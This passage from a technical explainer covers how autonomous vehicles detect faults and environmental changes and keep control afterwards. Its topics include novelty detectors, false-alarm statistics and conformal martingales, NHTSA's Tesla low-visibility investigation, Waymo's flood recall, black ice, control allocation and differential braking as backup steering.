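The detector still worked on straights. In bends, where the learning controller corrected most, the detector's output sometimes fell to zero, meaning complete certainty that the car was healthy. Gentler driving reduced the effect. On Algarve laps limited to 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the detector still flagged the extra weight in 83.6% of samples.

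The controller removed some of the evidence, and the network had also never trained on data from a car with this controller. Retraining the network on such data would show how much each cause contributes.

The drop may also matter less than it appears. If the network flags 54% of samples during a lasting fault but under 1% on a healthy car, a CUSUM detector can easily find the fault by adding up the evidence over a few seconds. But every lap with the learning controller had a problem, so the experiment could not measure the network's false alarm rate on a healthy car with that controller.

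The controller may still contain evidence of a fault, because a learning controller changes the command and also stores part of its correction in its model of the car. A sudden change in that model is a sign that the car has changed. None of the network's twelve inputs contained this correction, so adding it would be a sensible next test.

### Faults in the computer that runs the network

Even when a neural network and its sensors are working properly, an error in the computer can make the network's output wrong. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) gives an example in which one flipped bit changed a steering output from 156.58° to −46.47°. Engineers call this silent data corruption, because the program keeps running and reports no error.

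Their method, Ranger, limits the values inside the network. It first runs the network on training data and records the largest value each selected layer produces. In use, it cuts any larger value down to that limit. This works because smaller errors going into most of the network's operations produce smaller errors coming out, and the final output usually tolerates small errors. If a layer normally produces values up to 10 and a flipped bit turns a 3 into a billion, Ranger cuts the value to 10, which reduces the error from about a billion to 7. In the steering example, it restored the output to 156.91°.

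In the driving networks, Ranger reduced the share of injected bit flips that corrupted the output from 23.76% to 2.49%. It added about 0.5% to the computing time on average, whereas running the network twice to compare the answers would double the work. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a car has 33 milliseconds to process each image. One object detector they cite already takes 25.5 milliseconds, which leaves too little time for a second run on the same processor.

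Chen and colleagues mainly tested Ranger by flipping one bit per run in the arithmetic circuits, assuming that error-correcting codes protected the memory. They also tested it with several flipped bits. They studied momentary errors, so the results do not show how well Ranger would work on a permanently damaged circuit. Ranger also does not correct errors that stay within the normal range, which may be why some corruption remained.

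Ranger corrects values without raising an alarm. In one image-recognition network, healthy values exceeded the limits in 5 of 50,000 unseen cases, so at 30 images a second, an alarm on every correction would produce a false alarm about every six minutes. A monitor could instead count corrections and raise an alarm only when the same layer needs them repeatedly, because a damaged circuit keeps producing errors, while a stray particle rarely strikes the same place twice.

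## Detecting sudden changes in the environment

Visibility or tyre grip can drop suddenly without any component failing. Low sun can wash out a camera image, a lorry can raise a cloud of dust, and a wet road can freeze in the shade of a bridge. The usual protection for a neural network is an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the network's training data. It does not determine whether the network's output is wrong or whether the vehicle is in danger.

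| Situation | Unusual input? | Wrong output? | Danger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange sky from a distant wildfire, lane clearly visible | Yes | No | No |
| Network misses a car parked across an ordinary street | No | Yes | No |
| Network misses a pedestrian stepping into an ordinary street | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low sun hides a stopped car ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black ice on a road that looks dry | No | No | Yes |

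In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out that unusual data can be safe and familiar data can be dangerous. The best image classifier they cite is wrong on about 9% of test images in the ImageNet benchmark, even though those images come from the same source as the training images.

A monitor that detects every unusual frame can still miss many of the network's errors. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 camera frames are unusual, and that the network is wrong on 20% of the unusual frames and 1% of the rest. It makes 100 errors on unusual frames and 95 on ordinary ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 500 unusual frames but catch only 51% of the errors, and four out of five of its alarms would be for frames the network interpreted correctly. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend scoring monitors on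 how well they detect wrong predictions.

The kind of change affects which reaction will help. Ferreira and colleagues use the term "covariate shift" for cases where familiar things look different, for example in fog or at night. Filtering the image or using a backup sensor can help. A semantic shift involves a known type of object with unfamiliar features, such as an overturned truck. A spare camera doesn't help here because the original image is already clear. In a third kind of change, an object appears that the network has no label for. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images whose labels do not include dogs. A better image can't produce the right label, so the car needs a reaction that works without one, such as avoiding anything solid.

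### Three ways to measure novelty

The first common method measures distance in feature space. Inside a neural network, an image becomes a list of numbers, called features, that summarise its content. The monitor records the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features $\phi(x)$ over the training data. For a new image, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu)}$$

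The covariance matters because features tend to vary together. Suppose two features measure the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road, both in standard deviations from their means, and their correlation is 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1, which is normal for a sunny day. If the sky is 2 above average and the road is 2 below, the distance is 8.9, even though each value is as common by itself as in the first case.

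This check takes little extra computation because the network already calculates the features. But training tends to make a network keep only the information its task requires. A network that has learned to ignore road texture may give fresh snow and pale concrete nearly the same features, so the distance stays small.

The second method is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. They should agree on familiar inputs. If five networks estimate the distance to the car ahead as 40, 41, 39, 40 and 40 metres, the standard deviation is 0.6 metres. If glare changes the estimates to 40, 65, 22, 51 and 90 metres, the standard deviation rises to 23 metres, and the planner should not rely on any of them.

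For classifiers, the usual measure separates disagreement from shared doubt:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. $p_m$ is the output of network $m$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ networks. If every network gives an ambiguous image a 50% probability of containing a pedestrian, $I$ is zero because their outputs are the same. If half give 100% and half give 0%, the average is still 50%, but $I$ reaches its maximum of 0.69.

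An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computing of one, and a single object detector can already take most of the time a car has to process each image. A more serious problem is that networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If glare completely hides a stopped car, all five may classify the road as empty, and their disagreement is then zero.

The third method uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. It is less reliable on images because the error depends on how detailed an image is, as well as how familiar. A leafy street on a normal day has thousands of small edges that the autoencoder blurs, which raises the error even though the scene is familiar. Thick fog is almost uniform grey and easy to reconstruct, so the error can fall just as the camera stops being useful. An alarm for unusually low errors would help in fog, but a blank wall would also trigger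 it.

### False alarms at ten frames a second

A camera taking 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of healthy frames would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Drivers would not tolerate that many warnings, and a driverless car could not brake for all of them.

Engineers commonly require several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging all five of a particular set of frames would be $0.01^5$, or one in 10 billion. A false alarm would occur about once in 32 years of continuous driving.

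Errors in successive frames are not independent, because the frames are almost identical. If a wet patch of road confuses the detector in one frame, it is still in view a tenth of a second later. Let $q$ be the chance that a wrongly flagged frame follows another. Runs of false alarms have an average length of $1/(1-q)$ frames, and a share $q^4$ of them reach five frames, so the number of false alarms per hour is

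$$N_5 = 360\,(1-q)\,q^4$$

| Chance $q$ that a false alarm continues | Separate runs per hour | Runs of at least five frames per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent errors) | 356 | 0.0000036 |
| 50% | 180 | 11 |
| 90% | 36 | 24 |

At 90%, the five-frame rule removes only a third of the runs. To cut the rate to one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the rule would need about 100 frames in a row, or 10 seconds, and by then the car may have passed whatever it needed to detect. A faster camera doesn't solve this, because frames taken closer together are even more alike.

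Requiring five flags in a row also delays real alarms. If the detector flags every frame after the change, the alarm takes up to five frames, or 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres. If it flags each frame independently with 80% probability, the alarm takes an average of about 10 frames, or 1 second. Requiring five flags among the last seven frames would tolerate some missed frames but let through more false alarms.

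A false alarm rate per frame is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector would behave in a car. Counting separate false alarms per hour on recorded drives is more useful, because the recordings contain the real correlation between frames. The acceptable number depends on how the car reacts to an alarm. It could leave slightly more room ahead several times an hour without bothering anyone, but one needless emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous.

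### Adding up evidence with a conformal martingale

Counting consecutive flagged frames discards information, because a frame just over the threshold counts as much as an extremely strange one. A conformal martingale uses each frame's score, not just whether it crosses the threshold. Like conformal thresholds, it relies on ranking scores, but it tests a continuing stream of data instead of one sample at a time.

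Each new frame gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of frames so far that were at least as strange:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n\, \#\{i \le n : s_i = s_n\}}{n}$$

Here $s_i$ is the novelty score of frame $i$, and $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the order of the frames carries no information, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Repeated small p-values are evidence of a change.

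The monitor then makes a series of imaginary bets that p-values will be small. It starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after every frame:

$$M_n = M_{n-1} \times \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p_n}}$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. These bets are fair, because the multiplier averages exactly 1 when p-values are evenly spread. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, then limits how often the monitor can get rich by luck:

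$$P(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha$$

If the balance starts at 1 and the alarm is set at 1,000 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the car drives. Each frame with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the balance by 5, so five such frames multiply it by $5^5 = 3{,}125$, which is enough to trigger the alarm from the starting balance.

The balance rarely stays at 1, though, because betting on change during normal driving shrinks it. After a minute at 10 frames a second, it has typically fallen by a factor of about $e^{116}$, and recovering would take 72 strange frames, or 7 seconds. The remedy, as in CUSUM (the running-sum test for residuals), is to reset the balance to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this reset, a threshold of $c$ guarantees an average of at least $c$ frames between false alarms, but it no longer limits the chance of ever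 raising one. For an average of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, $c$ is 36 million, which a balance starting at 1 reaches after 11 frames with p-values of 0.01, or 1.1 seconds.

Conformal martingales assume that the order of the frames carries no information, which is untrue of video. A drive through a tunnel might produce 20 strange frames in a row, multiplying the martingale's value by about $10^{14}$ and raising an alarm although nothing is wrong. The alarm is technically correct, since the tunnel is a change from the road before it. Testing one frame every few seconds reduces the dependence between frames but slows detection. Conformal martingales are therefore better suited to less urgent checks, such as whether the whole drive differs from the training data, than to emergencies. Even for these checks, a monitor that adds every new frame to its comparison list will gradually stop flagging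 snow as unusual.

### Predicting failure instead of novelty

A monitor can try to predict a specific failure, such as the vehicle leaving its lane within the next 3 seconds. Engineers run the controller in simulation, record when it fails, and train a second network to estimate the probability of failure from the controller's features and the vehicle's motion. This estimate is fitted to recorded failures, unlike the controller's own confidence, which can be high even when the controller is wrong.

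A probability of failure also makes it easier to choose a reaction. If a reaction prevents the failure, it is worthwhile when

$$p_{\text{failure}} > \frac{\text{cost of reacting needlessly}}{\text{cost of the failure}}$$

Suppose a failure does 500 units of harm, a needless slowdown 1 unit, and a needless emergency stop on a motorway 50. The car should slow down once the probability of failure exceeds 0.2%, and make an emergency stop only above 10%. A novelty score, such as a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9, isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with these thresholds to decide whether to brake.

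The network that Reuter and colleagues built for damaged cars is an example of this approach. It predicts how far a car will deviate from its path, which directly measures how well the car will perform its task. If the upper end of the predicted interval is 0.9 metres and the car has 0.75 metres of clearance on each side, the planner should choose a slower or gentler path, whether or not the input is unusual. The test covered weakened and failed actuators, so the results do not extend to fog or ice.

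A failure predictor is itself trained on data and can be wrong in conditions that data didn't cover. A novelty detector can indicate when to stop relying on the predictor, which is a narrower task than deciding when to brake.

Some dangers need no learned prediction. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. A similar rule for poor visibility requires the car to be able to stop within the distance $S$ that it can see:

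$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le S$$

With a reaction time $t_r$ of 0.5 seconds and braking at $b = 6$ m/s², a car that can detect obstacles 50 metres away may travel at up to 78 km/h. If it can detect them only 30 metres away, the limit falls to 58 km/h. The calculation depends on how far away the perception software can currently detect an obstacle. This distance is hard to estimate in glare, but an error in metres is easier to reason about than an error in a novelty score.

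### Tesla's visibility monitor

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects poor visibility soon enough to warn the driver. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead, and the driver must supervise it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the cars also used radar until Tesla began dropping it in mid-2021. Tesla also introduced a "degradation detection system", meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough. New and existing cars received it as a software update.

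NHTSA opened its investigation into Tesla's FSD in low visibility in October 2024 after four crash reports. The investigation grew to cover nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The fatal crash was on 28 November 2023, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the car struck a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

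Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

Tesla has also said that it can avoid the problem instead of detecting it. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the network uses the camera's raw light measurements before they are processed into an ordinary picture, which could preserve detail in very bright areas. It would not recover light blocked by dust or fog, which are also among the conditions under investigation. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

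On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). The document that opened this stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents for review. It extends the concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

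A letter to Tesla on 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for the time taken by each step, much as an engineer would divide up a fault-tolerant time interval:

- from the moment something that obscures the view first appears until the system recognises poor visibility
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
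- from the alert until the system disengages

The system must recognise the problem and alert the driver, and the driver must react, before the last safe intervention time, after which braking comes too late. Suppose glare hides the road when a car travelling at 30 m/s is 150 metres from a stationary obstacle. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², braking must start within 2.5 seconds. If the driver reacts in 1.27 seconds, the average for partial automation in the crosswind experiment, the system has 1.2 seconds to recognise the glare and raise the alert. If the driver takes 2.72 seconds, the average from takeover research, the car hits the obstacle even if the alert is instant.

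The alert may also have become easier to miss. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Research on takeovers has found that people respond faster to alerts they can hear or feel. In its letter, NHTSA asks what led to the change and whether Tesla studied its effect on safety. NHTSA also quotes public statements that could lead drivers to expect no such alert, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

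NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. It requests the number of correct and incorrect results from two versions of the detector, their thresholds, and how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust. It asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases. Raising a threshold to reduce needless braking would have that effect, though nothing NHTSA has published shows that Tesla did so.

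The nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails, because investigators selected them for their bad outcomes and the documents do not record how many alerts came in time. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In its letter, NHTSA requests monthly mileage under FSD, which would help relate the number of crashes to the distance driven.

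Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the nine crashes and needless braking. The answer about the intervals was still due in August. NHTSA does not appear to have published any of the answers, and by early December 2026 it had apparently neither closed the case nor sought a recall.

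### Waymo's flooded roads

Waymo's 2026 recall over flooded roads involves a failure to respond adequately to a detected hazard. On 20 April, an empty driverless car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down, and carried on. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect.

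A better detector would not have helped this car, because the defect the report describes lies in how the car reacted to the water. The report does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, but stopping from 40 mph on a wet road takes about 40 metres at a deceleration of 4 m/s², and less if the car has already slowed. Slowing is a sensible response to a puddle but not to a flood, so the planner needed either an estimate of the depth or a rule for what to do without one.

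On the same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Avoiding a hazard is more reliable than recognising it at speed, but only if someone can predict it, and a forecast can warn of heavy rain but not of a burst water main.

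Stopping can also cause problems, since a stalled car can block other traffic, but that is usually better than driving into deep water. Several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when floods of up to three feet hit San Francisco in November 2026, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which relays a report from the local site SFist.

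### Ice that no camera shows

Black ice is harder to see than flood water because it is a thin, clear layer that can look like dry or damp asphalt. A camera image may therefore be both familiar and correctly interpreted even though the car has lost most of its grip. In the notation for the control loop, $f$ has changed but $h$ has not, so the change has to be detected from the car's motion.

The grip limit, the largest acceleration the tyres can produce in any direction, is $\mu g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 on ice. Braking at this limit from 100 km/h, a car stops in about 49 metres on dry asphalt and 390 metres on ice. To follow a bend of 380 m radius at that speed, it needs a lateral acceleration of 2.0 m/s², but ice provides only 1.0 m/s². The car therefore accelerates outwards relative to the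 lane at about 1.0 m/s², and with 0.75 metres to spare it crosses the lane line after 1.2 seconds.

This resembles a steering fault, but a backup steering motor would achieve nothing, because the tyres are already at their limit. The car has to slow down before the bend. That means detecting the ice on a straight road, where a car at constant speed hardly uses its grip. The accelerations it has achieved only give a lower limit:

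$$\mu \ge \frac{\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2}}{g}$$

Here $a_x$ is the acceleration along the road and $a_y$ the acceleration across it. If a car brakes gently at 0.5 m/s² without sliding, $\mu$ must be at least 0.05, which is true of both ice and dry asphalt. Low friction is hard to detect for the same reason as weak brakes, which look normal until the car uses them.

Braking briefly can reveal the ice. Suppose a car of 1,845 kg brakes all four wheels equally, hard enough to slow it at 1.5 m/s² on a dry road. Each tyre needs about 690 N of grip, but ice with $\mu = 0.1$ provides only 450 N. If the wheel has a radius of 0.3 m and a moment of inertia of 1 kg m², the remaining 240 N of braking force slows its rim at about 22 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the rim is turning 2.2 m/s slower than the car is moving, a difference that ordinary wheel-speed sensors can measure. On a dry road, the wheel barely slips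 and the car slows by 0.15 m/s in the same time. The test would have to be short, with the wheels straight and no one close behind.

Even a perfect test of grip measures only the road under the tyres. A patch of ice may begin 50 metres later, on a bridge that has cooled faster than the road around it. A temperature near freezing, a wet surface and a warning from another car that has just slipped are each weak evidence, but they justify a lower speed because the car can have them before it reaches the ice. Waymo used forecasts and maps for floods for the same reason. Wheel slip can then confirm or correct the estimate while the car still has room to slow down.

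## Classical fault-tolerant control

After a fault, the controller has to manage a vehicle that responds differently. Passive fault-tolerant control uses one fixed control law designed to work both with and without a given set of faults. Active fault-tolerant control changes the law to suit the fault. This requires a monitor to first detect the fault and report it to the controller (Mancinelli, Voß and Smeur, 2025).

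*Fault-tolerant Control System Design and Analysis* (Jiang, 2003) compares passive and active fault-tolerant controllers. A passive controller is simple to implement, but it is hard to design for many faults and cannot handle unforeseen ones. An active controller can potentially handle many more faults, including some unforeseen ones, but it is more complex and has to make decisions in real time.

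### The price of a fixed control law

A simple steering model shows what a passive law gives up. Let $y$ be the error in the car's heading. The controller steers against the error with gain $k$, the steering has effectiveness $\gamma$, and the car responds after a delay $T$:

$$\dot y(t) = -\gamma k\, y(t - T), \qquad \text{stable only if } \gamma k T < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, $\gamma k$ must stay below 7.9 per second. The table compares three gains for a healthy car and one whose steering has lost 80% of its effectiveness. Each time listed is how long the error takes to fall by two-thirds.

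| Gain $k$ (per second) | Healthy car | Car with 20% effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4 s, hardly any overshoot | 2.5 s |
| 5 | Overshoots by half the original error | 0.9 s |
| 10 | Unstable | 0.4 s, hardly any overshoot |

A passive design might use a gain of 5. The healthy car then weaves after every correction because the gain was chosen to handle a fault that may never happen.

More sophisticated control laws can make this performance loss small. *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems* (2026) compares controllers that set the angle of turbine blades. The best passive controller performed nearly as well with faults as a standard controller did without them. The paper also reports that a sensor gain fault, in which the sensor scales the true value, needs active compensation. Feedback drives the sensor's reading to the target, so if the sensor reads 80%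 of the true value, the true value settles 25% above the target. Raising the controller's gain doesn't correct this error.

A fixed control law also cannot use new information about a fault. In the simulations of *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025), a passive controller followed its target imperfectly under a mild fault and worse under a severe one. Its commands disturbed the system enough for a monitor to estimate the fault fairly quickly, but the controller could not use the estimate.

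### Switching between prepared controllers

The simplest active method is to prepare a controller for each fault and switch to it after the diagnosis. In the steering example, the car normally uses a gain of 2 and switches to 10 when a monitor detects an 80% loss. Engineers can test each controller in advance, but 20 faults need 20 controllers, and covering every pair of faults takes another 190.

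If the diagnosis misses a fault, the car keeps its slow response of 2.5 seconds. A false alarm is worse, because a gain of 10 makes a healthy car unstable. Correct diagnosis can also be difficult. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) describes trials on a model of a satellite that had lost torque about one axis. Without test signals, the program failed to identify the fault in more than 45% of trials, even with a long window of data. The delay also grew in proportion to the length of the window.

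Commands can jump when a vehicle switches controllers, so engineers usually start the new controller from the last command of the old one. Rapid switching back and forth can also make the vehicle unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. A minimum time between switches prevents this, but it keeps a wrongly chosen controller active for longer.

Hybrid designs combine passive and active control. *Application of advanced fault-tolerant control techniques* (Amin, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for electric vehicles. In the steering example, the car could move to a gain of 5 at the first sign of a fault, since that gain is stable with or without the fault. It would move to 10 only once the monitor had detected the fault with high confidence.

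### Hiding the fault from the controller

Another active method keeps the existing controller unchanged and puts a small program between it and the damaged vehicle. This suits learned controllers because the network needs no retraining.

A virtual sensor is a program that replaces a faulty sensor's reading with an estimate. If the gyroscope fails, for example, the car can calculate its turn rate from the speeds of the right and left wheels, $(v_R - v_L)/w$, where $w$ is the distance between them. The estimate is usually less accurate than the sensor it replaces. With $w = 1.5$ m, a 0.5% error in the radius of one wheel at 20 m/s causes an error of 3.8 degrees per second, which is more than half the turn rate that 1 degree of steering produces at that speed. The car therefore needs to calibrate the estimate while the gyroscope still works. Amin and colleagues describe a related design for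 anti-lock brakes, in which an observer estimates the error in a wheel-speed sensor, but it handles only one faulty sensor at a time.

For an actuator fault, the program is a virtual actuator, which translates the old controller's command into commands for parts that still work. If the steering fails, a car can turn by braking harder on one side, a technique known as differential braking. Jonasson and Thor (2018), in *Steering Redundancy for Self-Driving Vehicles using Differential Braking*, give a model of a 1,700 kg car from which the translation follows. A front-wheel angle $\delta$ and a difference $F_b$ in braking force between the two sides have the same steady effect on the car's path when

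$$F_b = \frac{2\,C_f C_r L}{w\,(C_f + C_r)}\,\delta$$

Here $L$ is the distance between the axles, and $C_f$ and $C_r$ are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear axles, meaning the sideways force the tyres produce per unit of slip angle. With this car's values, the virtual actuator brakes one side with about 3,060 N for each degree of steering the old controller commands.

A difference in timing may still affect the old controller. Jonasson and Thor model the brakes with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for the steering. A slower response lowers the largest stable gain, so a network that learned to drive with quick steering might start to make the car weave.

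### Sharing the work between actuators

Control allocation separates how much force the vehicle needs from which actuators supply it. The controller sets a demand $v$, and an allocation program finds commands $u$ that meet it:

$$B\,\Gamma u = v$$

The matrix $B$ describes what each actuator does when healthy, and $\Gamma$ contains the effectiveness of each one. If there are more actuators than demands, many sets of commands work. The one with the smallest sum of squares is

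$$u = \Gamma B^\top \left(B\,\Gamma^2 B^\top\right)^{-1} v$$

Suppose two equal actuators share a demand of 1, so each receives a command of 0.5. Actuator 1 then falls to 40% effectiveness. With a correct diagnosis, the formula gives commands of $0.4/1.16 = 0.345$ for actuator 1 and $1/1.16 = 0.862$ for actuator 2, so the healthy actuator meets most of the demand.

| Situation | Command 1 | Command 2 | Output |
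| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both healthy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Actuator 1 at 40%, no reaction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Actuator 1 at 40%, correct diagnosis | 0.345 | 0.862 | 1.00 |
| Actuator 1 at 40%, actuator 2 blamed | 0.862 | 0.345 | 0.69 |

Identifying the wrong actuator as faulty is no better than doing nothing, and it is much worse when the fault is more severe. If actuator 1 is at 10%, doing nothing gives an output of 0.55, while identifying actuator 2 as the faulty one gives 0.20. Identifying the right actuator but misestimating the severity of its fault does less harm. If the monitor estimates that the actuator is at 60% when it is actually at 40%, the output is still 0.91.

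Ordinary feedback could also restore the output without diagnosis, by raising both commands to 0.714. This takes time, and the sum of squared commands is 18% higher than with the correct allocation. It also leaves the actuators unbalanced, so if they are the left and right wheel motors of a car, the car gets its full driving force but pulls to one side.

The formula does not account for actuator limits. If each command can be at most 0.8, the 0.862 in the table is impossible, but commands of 0.5 and 0.8 still give an output of 1. Finding such combinations requires an optimisation that includes the limits. Of the 172 publications on road vehicles that Stolte surveyed, 44 solve an optimisation while the car drives and 22 use a formula worked out in advance. Simpler methods divide the force equally or according to the load on each tyre, and cannot directly account for how much force a tyre can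 transmit.

### Redundancy sets the ceiling

If actuator 1 falls to 10% and both limits are 0.8, the largest possible output is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.88$. The demand of 1 is out of reach even with a perfect diagnosis. For any set of actuators that push in the same direction, the ceiling is

$$v_{\max} = \sum_i \gamma_i\, u_{i,\max}$$

With two actuators each limited to 0.8, a demand of 1 can be met only if the weak one keeps at least 25% of its effectiveness. Below that, no control law can meet the demand, and the planner has to reduce it. If the demand is the sideways force needed in a bend, 12% less force means driving about 6% slower, because the force grows with the square of the speed.

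Jiang calls redundancy the key to any fault-tolerant control system and recommends that a fault should use up spare capacity before it reduces performance. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) simulates a drone with both wings and rotors, in which three rotors lose half their thrust and the control surfaces lose 20% of their effect. The controller uses the healthy rotors' spare capacity, speeding them up to compensate without diagnosing the faults. But the elevator, which pitches the drone up or down, is already at its limit, so its deflection falls to 80% of the maximum and the controller cannot increase it.

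Diagnosing a fault can help the vehicle get closer to the best performance its remaining actuators allow. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) simulates a drone with two dead rotors and an elevator at half effectiveness. With a robust controller that reallocated control among the actuators, the drone rolled and yawed much less and completed the transition to winged flight sooner than with the same kind of controller without reallocation. The allocation program made more use of the ailerons and rudders, which still had movement to spare.

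Vehicles without enough spare capacity have to give up a function when a component fails. A drone with four rotors has just enough actuators to control its thrust, roll, pitch and heading. *Experimental System Design of an Active Fault-Tolerant Quadrotor* (Yeom, Balu T M B and colleagues, 2024) shows one flying with two of its motors subject to failure, but it spins about four times a second and so can't hold a heading.

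### Steering with the brakes

Most modern cars already have the hardware for differential braking, because electronic stability control brakes each wheel separately. Jonasson and Thor found that differential braking can turn a car much less sharply than steering can. Full braking on one side of their car produces a force difference of about 8,340 N between the two sides on a dry road, equivalent to 2.7 degrees of steering. The tightest turn this allows has a radius of 59 m. Below 50 km/h, the sideways acceleration stays under 3 m/s², which they take as the limit of normal driving. Ordinary steering can reach 3 m/s² at 16 km/h.

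A car without steering has about half a second to react in the 380 m bend at 100 km/h. In their model, following the bend with the front wheels held straight would take about 1,940 N of braking force. The brakes can produce more than four times that on a dry road, but only about 830 N on ice.

If nothing holds the front wheels straight, the result also depends on a small detail of the suspension. The scrub radius is the sideways distance on the ground between the axis about which a front wheel steers and the centre of its tyre. Braking one front wheel pulls on this lever and turns both front wheels, either into the bend or out of it. Jonasson and Thor derive the largest sideways acceleration as

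$$a_{y,\max} = \frac{\mu g}{4\,l_r}\left(w + \frac{l_y}{l_x}\,(2l_f + l_r)\right)$$

Here $l_y$ is the scrub radius, $l_x$ is the lever arm along the tyre (77 mm in their car), and $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the centre of gravity to the axles. The formula ignores friction in the steering.

| Scrub radius | Largest sideways acceleration, dry road |
| --- | --- |
| −15 mm | 1.2 m/s² |
| 0 mm | 2.5 m/s² |
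| +7 mm | 3.0 m/s² |
| +10 mm | 3.3 m/s² |

The 380 m bend requires a lateral acceleration of 2.0 m/s², so a change of 25 mm determines whether the car can follow it. Jonasson and Thor confirmed the direction of the effect by fitting spacers to the wheels of a real car. The test car in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) had the unfavourable geometry, and its steering turned in the opposite direction to the one in which the brakes were turning the car. It still completed an evasive manoeuvre with braking alone.

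*Sensitivity Analysis toward Differential Braking as Backup Steering Functionality* (Salzwedel, Iatropoulos and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the available sideways acceleration is close to what ordinary driving needs. Scrub radius, steering friction and rear tyre stiffness all affect it. Car makers can choose these values, but only if they plan for the backup when designing the chassis.

The method has reached production as a last resort. Mercedes-Benz's steer-by-wire system for the EQS has two signal paths, and the company says that if both fail, rear-axle steering and braking individual wheels can still control the car's direction. Its million test kilometres cover the steer-by-wire system as a whole, so they are little evidence of how well this backup works. ISO's steer-by-wire standard also allows the brakes and drivetrain to help keep a car on its path, and sets speed limits for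 each stage of degradation.

### Wheel motors and burst tyres

Research has concentrated on cars with a separate motor for every wheel, which are still rare. Of the publications Stolte surveyed, 107 involve this layout, partly because it is easy to simulate. The fault studied most often is a motor that stops producing torque, with 66 publications, followed by reduced torque, with 54. For steering, 35 publications cover wheels stuck at an angle and 23 cover wheels that turn freely.

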